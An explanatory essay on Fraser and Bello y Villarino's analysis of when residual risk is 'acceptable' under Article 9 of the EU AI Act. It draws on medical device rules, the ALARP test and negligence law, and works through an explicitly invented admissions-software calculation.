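# Henry Fraser on Reasonableness and Acceptable Risk in AI Regulation

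## The article and the legal question it addresses

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) permits the sale of AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, provided the seller first reduces the risks to an "acceptable" level. The Act largely leaves open how low that level must be. Fraser (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, illustrates the question with an example. A developer has built a system that will evaluate university applications throughout Europe. Because the system is legally "high-risk", the developer must manage its risks until those that remain are acceptable. Some good applicants will still be denied places they deserved, and more testing or better data might always prevent a few of these mistakes. At some point the developer has to stop and put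 the system on the market, and needs a rule for deciding when.

Such a rule is a risk acceptability criterion. The summary condenses a longer article of the same name, Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, which the European Journal of Risk Regulation published in August 2023. Henry Fraser was then a research fellow at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane, working on law and accountability in data science. José-Miguel Bello y Villarino was a research fellow at the University of Sydney and, according to a footnote in the preprint, a Spanish diplomat on leave.

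The two first wrote about the subject in a working paper, *Where Residual Risks Reside*, in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the Act. As far as they knew, nobody had examined the clause in detail before. Their 2023 article came out while the Commission, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the elected European Parliament were negotiating the final text. The authors hoped to influence the result and accepted "the risk of shooting at a moving target".

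### What a provider has to do

The AI Act sorts systems into tiers. It bans a few kinds outright, including manipulative systems, and imposes only light transparency duties on certain low-risk uses. Most of the text regulates the tier between these, high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Or it may serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III, as the admissions system does. These purposes include decisions about access to education, jobs and essential services.

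The duty to manage risk falls on the "provider", the company or body that develops the system and places it on the market. In the current wording, given in *Article 9* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, risk management is a continuous process with four steps, repeated throughout the life of the system. First, the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. An obvious risk with the admissions system is that it ranks applicants from some schools or ethnic groups too low. Second, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. For example, a university might let the software reject people when the provider meant it only to sort files. Third, once the system is in use, the provider uses monitoring data to evaluate any further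 risks. Finally, the provider adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified.

Those measures start with design and development, where the provider must eliminate or reduce risks as far as the law requires. The provider must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give information, and where appropriate training, to the "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses the system, which here is the university. For the admissions system, the provider might retrain the system on more representative data, then add a human check on every rejection, then tell staff which applicants the system scores least reliably. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, who include many university applicants.

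The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk. The provider must assess it for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and must find it "acceptable" in both cases. Testing does not determine whether a risk is acceptable. A provider may know, for example, that its system wrongly rejects two in every hundred qualified applicants without knowing whether that is too many.

Usually nobody outside the company will answer that question before the system goes on sale. The AI Act follows the EU's general model for product law, in which the legislature sets broad requirements and European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write standards that supply the technical detail at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these "harmonised standards", a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Every high-risk system needs a conformity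 assessment, but by default the provider does it. A recital in the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, notes that among Annex III systems only biometric ones currently need an outside assessment body. The maker of the admissions software can therefore certify its own product.

Fraser calls standards and the "state of the art", the developed level of technical capability at a given time, a "pressure valve". A provider that has matched the state of the art can claim to have reduced a risk "as far as possible", even if those words might otherwise require more. This gives the people who write the standards much of the practical power to decide which risks applicants must accept.

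### Four versions of the rule

The acceptability rule was Article 9(4) in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. It is Article 9(5) in the Act as adopted, Regulation 2024/1689, because the legislators inserted a new paragraph 3. The Council and Parliament produced rival drafts in between. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gives the text that ministers approved on 6 December 2022, the date of a press release from the Council of the EU (2022). Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, and EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, shows them beside the Commission's wording. The Parliament column below uses the official amendment numbers.

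| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Regulation 2024/1689 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | "Known and foreseeable risks" of each system | Known and foreseeable risks "most likely to occur", and only those that design, development or technical information may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate | "Known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", including risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment (263); after sale, "emerging significant risks" (265) | "Known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, with the Council's limit to what a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate |
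| **Acceptability** | "Any residual risk", and the overall risk, "is judged acceptable" | Same words as the Commission | "Relevant residual risk", and the overall risk, "is reasonably judged to be acceptable" (268) | "Relevant residual risk", and the overall risk, "is judged to be acceptable" |
| **Design duty** | Eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" (269) | "In as far as technically feasible" |
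| **Weighing of benefits** | None in Article 9 | None in Article 9 | Testing serves partly to weigh measures against the system's "potential benefits and intended goals" (273) | None in Article 9 |
| **Stakeholders** | None in Article 9 | None in Article 9 | "When relevant, experts and external stakeholders" take part in design and development (269) | None in Article 9 |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino place both "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and "as far as technically feasible" under Amendment 269. In the official text, the first phrase is in Amendment 268, and Amendment 269 contains only the second, along with the reference to experts and stakeholders. The slip does not affect their argument.

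The Council's draft was also closer to the Commission's than Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest. They count it among the "more flexible approaches", though they call it more tentative than the Parliament's. But the Council kept the Commission's key phrases on the two points that matter most to them, the acceptability test and the design duty, and only narrowed the set of risks to which those phrases applied. A provider could ignore unlikely risks but had to reduce likely ones as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the limit to risks "most likely to occur" was perhaps too narrow, which is a reasonable concern because rare failures can be serious.

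Parliament changed the test itself. It added "reasonably", asked for "an appropriate and proportionate implementation" of the requirements (Amendment 267), and wanted the provider to tell the deployer about the residual risks and "the reasoned judgements made" about them (Amendment 268). The Commission's draft had required the provider to communicate the risks but not the reasoning. Under Parliament's version, a university buying the admissions system would also have learned why its maker thought the remaining errors were tolerable.

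The enacted article combines wording from the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament contributed "technically feasible", "relevant residual risk" and "appropriate and targeted" measures. The Council contributed the limit to risks that a provider may reasonably mitigate and a sentence about "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the various requirements. The enacted article omits most of what the paper had praised in the Parliament's version: the word "reasonably" in the acceptability test, the weighing of measures against benefits, the role for stakeholders and the duty to pass on reasons. It also omits "as far as possible", which leaves room for argument about how far a provider may take cost into account.

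### When the duty applies

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as university admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I.

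The postponement comes with a grace period. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling admissions software to private universities in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never have to make the judgment in Fraser's example.

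The 2026 regulation changed where Article 9 applies but not its text; the list of amendments goes from Article 6 to Article 10. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify when providers of product-linked systems may follow the relevant product law instead of particular AI Act requirements, including those of Article 9, if that law protects people at least as well. Article 9 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission is to add matching requirements to the machinery rules. Neither change affects Annex III uses such as admissions.

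### Why the clause matters, and what the authors argue

Scholars had paid little attention to the acceptability rule when the article appeared. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, had analysed Article 9 paragraph by paragraph, defined its undefined terms and suggested that the duty should extend to risk management across the provider's organisation. Tobias Mahler had written on proportionality in the Commission's proposal and warned that its broad definition of AI could impose a disproportionate burden, but he did not deal with Article 9(4) directly. Fraser and Bello y Villarino apply Mahler's concern to the question of when a provider may stop reducing risk.

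They chose this clause because they think it governs much more than risk management. Under Article 8(2), in all three drafts, providers must take the risk management system into account when they comply with the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data governance, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. If a small residual risk of bias is acceptable, the maker of the admissions system can stop correcting its training data sooner. If almost no residual risk is acceptable, every other duty becomes more expensive to meet. The legal link is loose, because a provider can take the risk management system into account without being bound by it. But several of the other requirements are open-ended. The Council of the EU's draft, for example, asks for "an appropriate level of accuracy", and a provider deciding what is appropriate has few better guides than its own judgment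 of which risks are tolerable.

The Act's two declared aims are also in tension in this clause. The Commission had promised trustworthy AI and, in the same document, rules "limited to the minimum necessary requirements". A strict criterion seems to serve trustworthiness, while a lenient one seems to keep requirements to a minimum.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino deny that the choice is so simple. First, they argue that "as far as possible" (AFAP) is unworkable because one more precaution is always available and the rule sets no stopping point, so companies will weigh the costs anyway without saying so. Second, they argue that reasonableness, the standard of care in negligence law, would keep the burden in proportion to the risk. It need not reduce trust, in their view, since a provider would have to justify the point at which it stopped. Third, they argue that regulators and the people affected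 must take part in these judgments, because every such judgment involves values and neither software companies nor technical standards bodies have the standing to decide alone how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable.

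## Medical devices and the rule "as far as possible"

The Commission's draft Article 9 for AI closely follows the wording of European medical device rules, which had required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" since the 1990s. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore look to devices for evidence of how the phrase works in practice. They find a long dispute about whether a manufacturer may consider cost when deciding that a device is safe enough.

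The dispute concerned ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which Europe adopts as EN ISO 14971. Its steps are much like those in Article 9, from identifying hazards to monitoring them after sale. It sets no acceptable level of risk. Under the 2007 text, reproduced in the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009), manufacturers decide for themselves what is acceptable, taking into account "the generally accepted state of the art". An annex described one way to do this, which was to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The 2009 European edition kept the same text and was a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer could weigh cost under ALARP and still expect the authorities to presume that it had met the legal requirements.

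### ALARP and gross disproportion

ALARP comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted a regulation requiring precautions so far as "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that this demanded less than everything physically possible. The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and was excused only if there was "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must weigh them before any accident happens (quoted at greater length in Bampton, 2025, *ALARP*). An AI provider deciding whether to release a system is in the same position.

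The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, still relies on this test, although SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act on which HSE's work rests. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. In less obvious cases, the employer is expected to adopt the measure unless it can show why it should not. This makes ALARP stricter than an ordinary cost–benefit analysis, since the employer would have to adopt even a measure that cost slightly more than the harm it prevented.

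According to HSE's guidance on cost–benefit analysis, the higher the risk, the further costs may exceed benefits before the excess counts as gross, and some HSE divisions have rules of thumb for the multiple. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, which they believe has a "fat tail" of unlikely but very serious risks. They suggest ALARP, which puts the burden of proof on the person creating the risk, as a possible compromise between the Commission's and the Parliament's drafts. They describe the tolerated disproportion as rising exponentially with risk, "at least in some quarters", but HSE's guidance is less exact. HSE has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and it notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count.

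Most ALARP decisions do not involve a calculation. HSE usually compares an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, which it decides on after discussions with employers, trade unions and others. The employer has to compare the risk with the sacrifice only where good practice is missing or does not fit, as may happen with a new technology. HSE also warns its staff against treating unusually strict precautions at a few companies as the legal minimum for everyone. The details of these guidelines may change, because HSE (2025) was reviewing the version for inspectors, which dates from 2001, though it did not intend to alter the principles of its wider framework for tolerable risk.

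### The Commission's objection

In November 2010 the Commission formally objected to several harmonised device standards, including EN ISO 14971. A month earlier, a routine international review had confirmed the ISO standard by a broad majority. Chuck Sidebottom and Dave Osborn, who managed standards for the manufacturers Medtronic and Philips, gave their account in Pharma IQ's *What Does Annex Z of EN/ISO 14971*, an interview ahead of a January 2013 conference. They said that responsibility for devices had moved in 2009 from the Commission's enterprise department to its consumer affairs department, and that the new officials read the old directives differently. Both men worked for companies that the stricter reading would burden, but the relevant wording of the directives had in fact stayed the same.

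The objection led to a new European edition of the standard, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012). CEN did not change the main text but revised the annexes that explain how the standard relates to EU law. The annex on the main device directive lists seven "content deviations", where the standard departed, or might seem to depart, from the directive. One of them is ALARP. The directive required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations", so they could no longer use ALARP to take cost into account. Fraser and Bello y Villarino attribute this clarification to ISO, working with the Commission, but ISO's own text did not change. Outside Europe, manufacturers could keep using the 2007 version, which included ALARP.

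The annex was strict in other respects too. Manufacturers could no longer discard negligible risks, fix a threshold of acceptability in advance, or stop after one safety measure because it had brought the risk below the threshold. But they could omit a measure that would not improve safety, and in every case they had to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefit. Even at its strictest, then, the rule excluded only financial considerations.

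The new edition replaced the old one on 31 July 2012, and the old one became obsolete the same day, according to Team-NB (2013), the European association of the "notified bodies" that certify medical devices. When Pharma IQ asked how manufacturers and certifiers were reacting, Osborn answered "with great confusion". Sidebottom said that on one reading almost no device then on the European market met the requirements, although patients were using millions of them safely every day.

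Guidance came two years later, in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Its working group included certifiers, manufacturers and trade associations. They complained that a strict interpretation of "as far as possible" left them not knowing "where to stop" and might keep safe, affordable devices from patients. They also had a good legal argument, because a recital in the main device directive said that its requirements to reduce risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". That is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on considering cost.

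The group then proposed stopping points of its own. A manufacturer should preferably reduce a risk to the level achieved by the measures in a harmonised standard or, failing that, another recognised standard. If neither existed, it could rely on historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop when further measures would not improve safety. The group also advised manufacturers to treat a risk as acceptable if it was unlikely to cause death or a serious deterioration in health, even though this threshold was much like the ones the annex had just ruled out. The Commission had not accepted the paper, but the people who certified devices had helped to write it.

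Some advice to manufacturers was less open. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote a March 2020 article in the trade publication BONEZONE, which suggested that a company wanting to consider the economic impact of risk "should create a separate document for that purpose". They read this as advice to conceal cost–benefit analyses, but it could also be ordinary advice to keep risks to the business out of a file about risks to patients. Either way, an assessor who read only the risk file would not learn how far cost had influenced the design, which supports their claim that a ban on considering cost makes decisions less transparent.

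### The 2017 definition and later practice

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 kept "as far as possible" but defined it. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to cut tissue. Lowering the power reduces some risks, but below a certain level the unit no longer works properly, and the patient loses more than the extra safety is worth. The Regulation does not require manufacturers to lower the power that far. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite this guidance as ISO TR 24972:2020, a misprint for ISO/TR 24971, the number on the title page of ISO (2020).

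The definition covers lost usefulness but not cost. The same ISO guidance lets a manufacturer consider whether a safety measure would make a device so expensive that it became unavailable, though not as an excuse for "unnecessary risk". But ISO guidance is international and cannot determine what European law allows. A manufacturer might argue that a device nobody can afford benefits nobody, so extreme costs affect the ratio of benefit to risk. This argument would help only where the cost threatened to keep the device off the market, so it would not justify omitting a measure that was merely expensive.

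Later accounts of practice differ on this point. StarFish Medical's *Medical Device Risk Management*, an updated version of a consultancy article that Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite, still advises that risk reduction must proceed "regardless of economic impact". Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, finds no remaining deviations between the 2019 edition of the standard and the Regulation. Van Vroonhoven works for Philips and belonged to the group that wrote the 2014 consensus paper, so this view is not independent. But the standards bodies had moved in the same direction. BSI, the British standards body, refers to the 2012 list as "perceived content deviations" in *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*.

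Van Vroonhoven describes companies setting their stopping points much as the certifiers proposed in 2014. The end point for reducing a risk "as far as possible" can come from international standards that contain "specific state-of-the-art technical solutions", or from limits in local regulations. Where neither exists, the company may use a chart that combines the probability of harm with its severity. Van Vroonhoven also interprets "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as "technically feasible in practice", which leaves out the weighing of cost that defines ALARP for HSE. In this account, the two supposedly opposed rules have become almost the same, and manufacturers satisfy both by following the standards.

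### The state of the art as a stopping point

Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to do the same, since the draft Act also referred them to the state of the art. The Commission's draft request for AI standards based its definition of that term on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, which do not necessarily include the latest experimental research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that referring providers to the state of the art only moves the question of how much risk reduction is enough. Providers will find the state of the art in the standards, but the people who write the standards must look to the state of the art too. The authors call the concept vague "to the point of being circular", since it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it.

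They do not use the following example from the device industry. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers were to judge acceptable risk in light of the state of the art. In the Pharma IQ interview, Sidebottom reported that the committee responsible for ISO 14971 considered the standard itself the state of the art for a management system. Anyone who followed both statements would end up relying on the manufacturer's own judgment.

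The definition also doesn't settle whether providers must match the best precautions available or only common ones. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that for devices the standard has come to mean something like current good practice in the industry. They warn that if the same happens in AI, large technology companies may set the level of precaution for everyone and change it for their own reasons. They cite a *New York Times* report from January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept and speed up its product reviews, so as not to fall behind OpenAI. They concede that the previous level of precaution may have been too high, but object that Google changed it because of competition rather than any view of the public interest.

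This criticism has merit, but much of it also applies to ALARP, since HSE settles most cases by good practice too. However, HSE recognises a practice as good enough only after judging that it satisfies the law, and an employer in a new field without an established practice must compare risk with sacrifice. An AI provider under the Commission's draft had no such test. The circularity also matters less where detailed product standards exist. A manufacturer of electrical medical equipment can follow IEC 60601-1, which is meant to provide state-of-the-art safety requirements and solutions. General language about technical capability gives the maker of university admissions software no comparable help in deciding how many wrongful rejections are too many.

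### How much the device history proves about AI

The evidence for Fraser and Bello y Villarino's account is thin and consists of a few papers, articles and presentations from manufacturers, certifiers and consultants, most of whom stood to gain from a looser rule. They give no figures on injuries, prices or the number of devices on sale before and after 2012. The documents are good evidence that the industry was confused and looked for ways to limit the rule, but they cannot show that patients were worse off, and the stricter reading may have made some devices safer.

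The sudden break with settled practice may also have caused the confusion. Manufacturers had worked under the words "as far as possible" for many years without a comparable outcry, until the Commission changed its interpretation and the old edition lapsed overnight. A new AI law would not cause such a break. The authors could reply that the earlier calm depended on ALARP, because companies could accept the phrase only while nobody applied it literally. This seems the more likely explanation, given how quickly the certifiers looked for stopping points, but the documents do not rule out the other.

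Their reading of the draft AI Act is more open to question. The Commission copied the device wording but left out the definition that refers to the benefit–risk ratio, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino infer that it wanted the narrow meaning. They admit that the reason for the omission is unclear. The Commission might equally have found the concept hard to move from medicine to software for schools, employers and banks. The omission also differs from the 2012 annex, which barred financial considerations but required benefits to be weighed, whereas draft Article 9 mentioned neither. The Commission's past hostility to ALARP suggests that it would have excluded cost from the AI rule too, but not that it would have required providers to make their systems useless, since it never required that of device manufacturers.

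Devices also differ from many high-risk AI systems in ways that make the judgment harder for AI. The harms in ISO 14971 are injuries and damage to health, property or the environment, while the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. A patient who undergoes electrosurgery bears most of the risk and receives most of the benefit, so it makes sense to weigh one against the other. With admissions software, the university saves time, but the applicants it wrongly rejects bear the harm. A provider could reduce wrongful rejections by sending more and more doubtful files to a human reader, until the software saved the university almost no time. The electrosurgical example suggests that the provider may stop before that point, but it doesn't show how much saved time would justify one applicant wrongly losing a place.

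## Negligence law and the weighing of precautions

After 2012, device makers did not know how much precaution was enough. Courts face the same question in negligence cases, because a person who causes harm is liable only if they took less care than a reasonable person would have in the circumstances. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore use negligence law to explain what "reasonably judged to be acceptable", the phrase in the Parliament's draft, would have required of an AI provider. They find that courts in common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States consider four factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the burden of taking precautions, and the effect of those precautions on the usefulness of the activity.

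### The four factors in court

In August 1947 a batsman at Cheetham Hill in Lancashire hit a ball out of the ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing outside her house almost 100 yards away. The cricket club had played there since about 1864, the top of the fence was 17 feet above the pitch, and only about six balls were known to have reached the road in 38 years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the club had not been negligent. Lord Porter accepted that the club could foresee such an accident, but required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it".

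Lord Reid thought *Bolton* was close to the borderline, and would have decided it differently if the risk had been more than "extremely small". He added that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". On that view, a high cost does not excuse a substantial risk. *Bolton* is therefore an awkward authority for weighing costs, although Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite it first among their cases for the four factors.

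Later English courts have read *Bolton* more broadly. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), the High Court took it to require courts to consider the chance of an accident, its potential seriousness and the measures available against it. A cricket ball had hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye on a path in Battersea Park, and a lower court had awarded her almost £17,000 in damages because the council had put up no warning. The High Court reversed the award because anyone on the path could see the match and the lower court had wrongly dismissed the statistics on how many games people played there. The judge also quoted the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a court consider whether a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity". The Act puts the fourth factor into statute, though the judge did not need it in a dispute about a warning sign.

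The same judgment cites *Miller v Jackson* (1977), in which a cricket club's balls repeatedly landed on its neighbours' property. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane considered the club negligent each time a ball did damage, given "the certainty that they are going to happen again". Admissions software is closer to *Miller* than to *Bolton*. Each applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected may be small, but a provider that has tested its system knows that it will wrongly reject some applicants every year.

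The best-known formula for weighing these factors comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but her attendant, the "bargee", had left 21 hours earlier, and nobody on board noticed the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a US federal appeals court had to decide whether the bargee's absence was negligent. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if

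B < P × L.

For example, if an accident has a one in 100 chance of happening and would cost €1 million, the owner must take any precaution against it that costs less than €10,000.

Hand put no figures on the barge case. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour, unless the bargee had some excuse. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden of a precaution can include more than money. The fourth factor, lost usefulness, also fits into B. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that courts rarely attempt the algebra, because probabilities and values are hard to fix. In their account, courts mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between precaution and risk, in either direction.

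Most EU countries do not have common-law systems, so the authors also turn to Article 4:102 of the European Group on Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law*, a proposal by scholars that binds no court. Article 4:102 requires the conduct of "the reasonable person in the circumstances". The relevant circumstances include the nature and value of the protected interest, the dangerousness of the activity, the expertise expected of the person, the foreseeability of the damage, any relationship of proximity or special reliance, and the availability and costs of precautions or alternative methods. A law-and-economics paper also called *The Principles of European Tort Law* finds this standard of fault consistent with economic reasoning.

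Fraser and Bello y Villarino see little essential difference between the European and common-law approaches. But the European list does not mention the usefulness of the activity, and it begins with the value of the interest at stake. That order suits a law meant to protect fundamental rights. The list is open-ended, so a court could still consider usefulness, but it would give a provider less support for trading applicants' interests against a university's convenience.

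### Three judgments about an AI system

The authors derive three judgments for AI providers from these sources. One is a cost–benefit judgment about whether a measure reduces risk enough to justify its cost. They argue that cost matters to the public as well as to the company, because providers pass it on in their prices and may not offer a useful system at all if it becomes too expensive. The most beneficial systems, such as those that improve medical triage or reduce bias in lending, may also be among the riskiest, because they are used where the stakes are high.

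Another is a risk–benefit judgment, which compares the system's risks with its usefulness, including any usefulness that safety measures would take away. In their example, lower speed limits prevent accidents but make driving less useful, which is why "we are not all driving around at five kilometres per hour". Likewise, a provider need not add so many checks to a diagnostic system that it no longer helps doctors avoid mistakes.

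The risk–benefit judgment can also count against the provider. If a system remains too dangerous for the good it does even after the provider has taken every available precaution, the provider should not release it. Critics who expect reasonableness only to relax the law tend to miss this. The Commission's phrase "as far as possible" sets how hard a provider must try, so a provider could satisfy it with a system that is still very harmful. The separate requirement that residual risk be "acceptable" would have to prevent this, but the Commission's draft did not specify what to compare the risk with.

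Finally, the provider must judge whether a risk is significant enough to need action. As risks get smaller, further precautions achieve less, and a company that spends money on trivial risks has less to spend on serious ones. The authors cite the Civil Liability Act 2002 of New South Wales, under which nobody is negligent for failing to take precautions against an insignificant risk.

### An invented calculation

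The following figures are invented. Suppose an admissions system wrongly rejects 500 qualified applicants a year, and the provider values the harm of each error at €2,000. The provider can adopt three measures in turn. The table compares each measure's annual cost with the value of the additional harm it prevents. Plain cost–benefit analysis requires a measure if it costs less than this value. For ALARP, the example treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times this value. No court or regulator has set that multiple for AI.

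| Measure | Annual cost | Further errors prevented | Value of those errors | Cost divided by value | Plain cost–benefit | ALARP, factor of 3 | Literal AFAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100,000 | 250 | €500,000 | 0.2 | Required | Required | Required |
| B | €400,000 | 100 | €200,000 | 2 | Not required | Required | Required |
| C | €4 million | 100 | €200,000 | 20 | Not required | Not required | Required |

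Plain cost–benefit analysis leaves 250 wrongful rejections a year, ALARP leaves 150, and a literal reading of "as far as possible" leaves 50.

The result depends on weighing each measure separately. A and B together cost €500,000 and prevent errors worth €700,000, so as a package they pass even the plain test. A provider that wanted to avoid B could package it with C. Together, B and C would cost €4.4 million and prevent errors worth €400,000, a ratio of 11 to 1, so ALARP would seem to excuse both. An assessor would need to see the separate figures to notice this.

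Even if the software passes the ALARP test, whether the remaining 150 errors are acceptable depends partly on the human process it replaces. If admissions staff used to reject 600 qualified applicants a year by mistake, the software spares 450 people. If they used to reject only 100, it harms 50 more people than before, and the provider would have to show that faster or cheaper admissions justify this. Otherwise, the provider must either pay for measure C, which would bring the errors below the human figure, or keep the system off the market. The risk–benefit judgment can therefore be stricter than ALARP. It is also harder to apply, because a university may never have measured its own staff's error rate.

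The calculation also leaves out who suffers the errors. Suppose there are 10,000 qualified applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to one ethnic group, and 120 of the 150 wrongful rejections fall on that group. The system then wrongly rejects 12 per cent of the group's qualified applicants and about 0.3 per cent of everyone else's. The total harm is still €300,000, so the answers in the table stay the same, but the comparison with the human process changes. If staff had spread their 600 errors evenly, 60 would have fallen on this group, so the software cuts errors overall by three quarters but doubles them for the group. A provider could put a higher price on errors that fall on a disadvantaged group, or set a separate limit on the difference between groups. The second option seems better, since unequal treatment is wrong in itself, even when other applicants gain. The pattern might also be unlawful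 discrimination, which a favourable total would not excuse.

### Objections to balancing

Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise the main objections themselves. Balancing requires judgments about the value of an activity and of the interests it affects, and people will disagree about both. Some critics doubt that courts can judge the trade-offs in the design of complex systems, and others think the reasonable person standard disguises judges' own preferences. A software company lacks the constitutional authority that judges have to make such decisions, and it has to decide before anyone has used the system. It also has a commercial interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs.

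Balancing might also weaken the precautionary principle, which favours caution when a new technology poses uncertain risks. In 2020 the European Parliament called for the "utmost precaution" in automated decisions in justice and law enforcement. The authors concede that "as far as possible" has some symbolic value, because it signals that the regulator "will not tolerate cowboys" and might discourage companies from cutting corners.

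They answer that the strict wording hides the value judgments but does not remove them. To protect precaution, they want the law to make clear that cost and risk do not carry equal weight, and that uncertainty counts in favour of caution. The Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible", partly conveys this. They think ALARP does so at least as well, and does not depend on other parts of Article 9 to keep the burden practicable.

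In the invented example, this reply constrains a self-interested provider. Suppose tests show only that measure B would prevent between 60 and 140 errors. A provider that chose the lowest figure could refuse the measure even under ALARP, because three times €120,000 is less than the measure's €400,000 cost. If doubts count in favour of caution, the provider must assume a higher figure and adopt B. But the cautious course is not always obvious. If staff wrongly reject 600 applicants a year and the software with measure A would wrongly reject 250, delaying the software for a year to develop B would mean 350 more wrongful rejections.

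The reply gives no basis for the €2,000 figure, on which much depends. A disproportion factor of three has the same effect as tripling the price of each error, so a provider can cancel part of the weighting by starting with a lower price. ALARP no longer requires B if each error is priced at €1,000, and it requires C as well as B at just over €13,300. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain how to weight the comparison in favour of precautions, but they offer no method for pricing a lost university place, let alone the humiliation of losing it because of one's ethnic origin. They might fairly reply that they never proposed a calculation, since they describe these judgments as qualitative. But a provider deciding whether to spend €400,000 still has to compare the money with something, and its decision will imply a price even if it doesn't name one.

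Past cases offer limited help. The authors say that reasonableness has a "rich jurisprudence", but much of it concerns physical injury and property damage. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a survey of American law, notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss and treat many privacy harms as too speculative. A wrongly rejected applicant usually suffers no physical injury, so a provider will find few decisions about similar harms. It can still borrow the method, because the AI Act does not depend on whether the applicant could sue.

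Choi also argues that reasonableness works less well where a community disagrees about its norms, as software developers long have about good practice. Choi thinks a standard of customary care, like the one American courts apply to doctors, may suit AI better. A developer that followed an established practice in the field, even a minority one, would then not be negligent. Developers would find this standard easier to follow than open-ended balancing, and courts could still condemn obviously bad practice. But it would largely let the industry decide how much precaution to take, which is what Fraser and Bello y Villarino dislike about the "state of the art".

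### Foreseeability and care along the value chain

This weighing assumes that the provider has foreseen the risk. In 2023 Fraser and Bello y Villarino called AI risks "emergent" and unpredictable, which might give a provider an excuse for not foreseeing a harm. Fraser took up this problem in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) with Nicolas Suzor, another legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology. They start from a common worry that negligence law cannot easily attribute responsibility along an AI "value chain", the series of companies and people that develop, supply and use a system. If many parties shaped an output and none predicted it, none may seem to be at fault.

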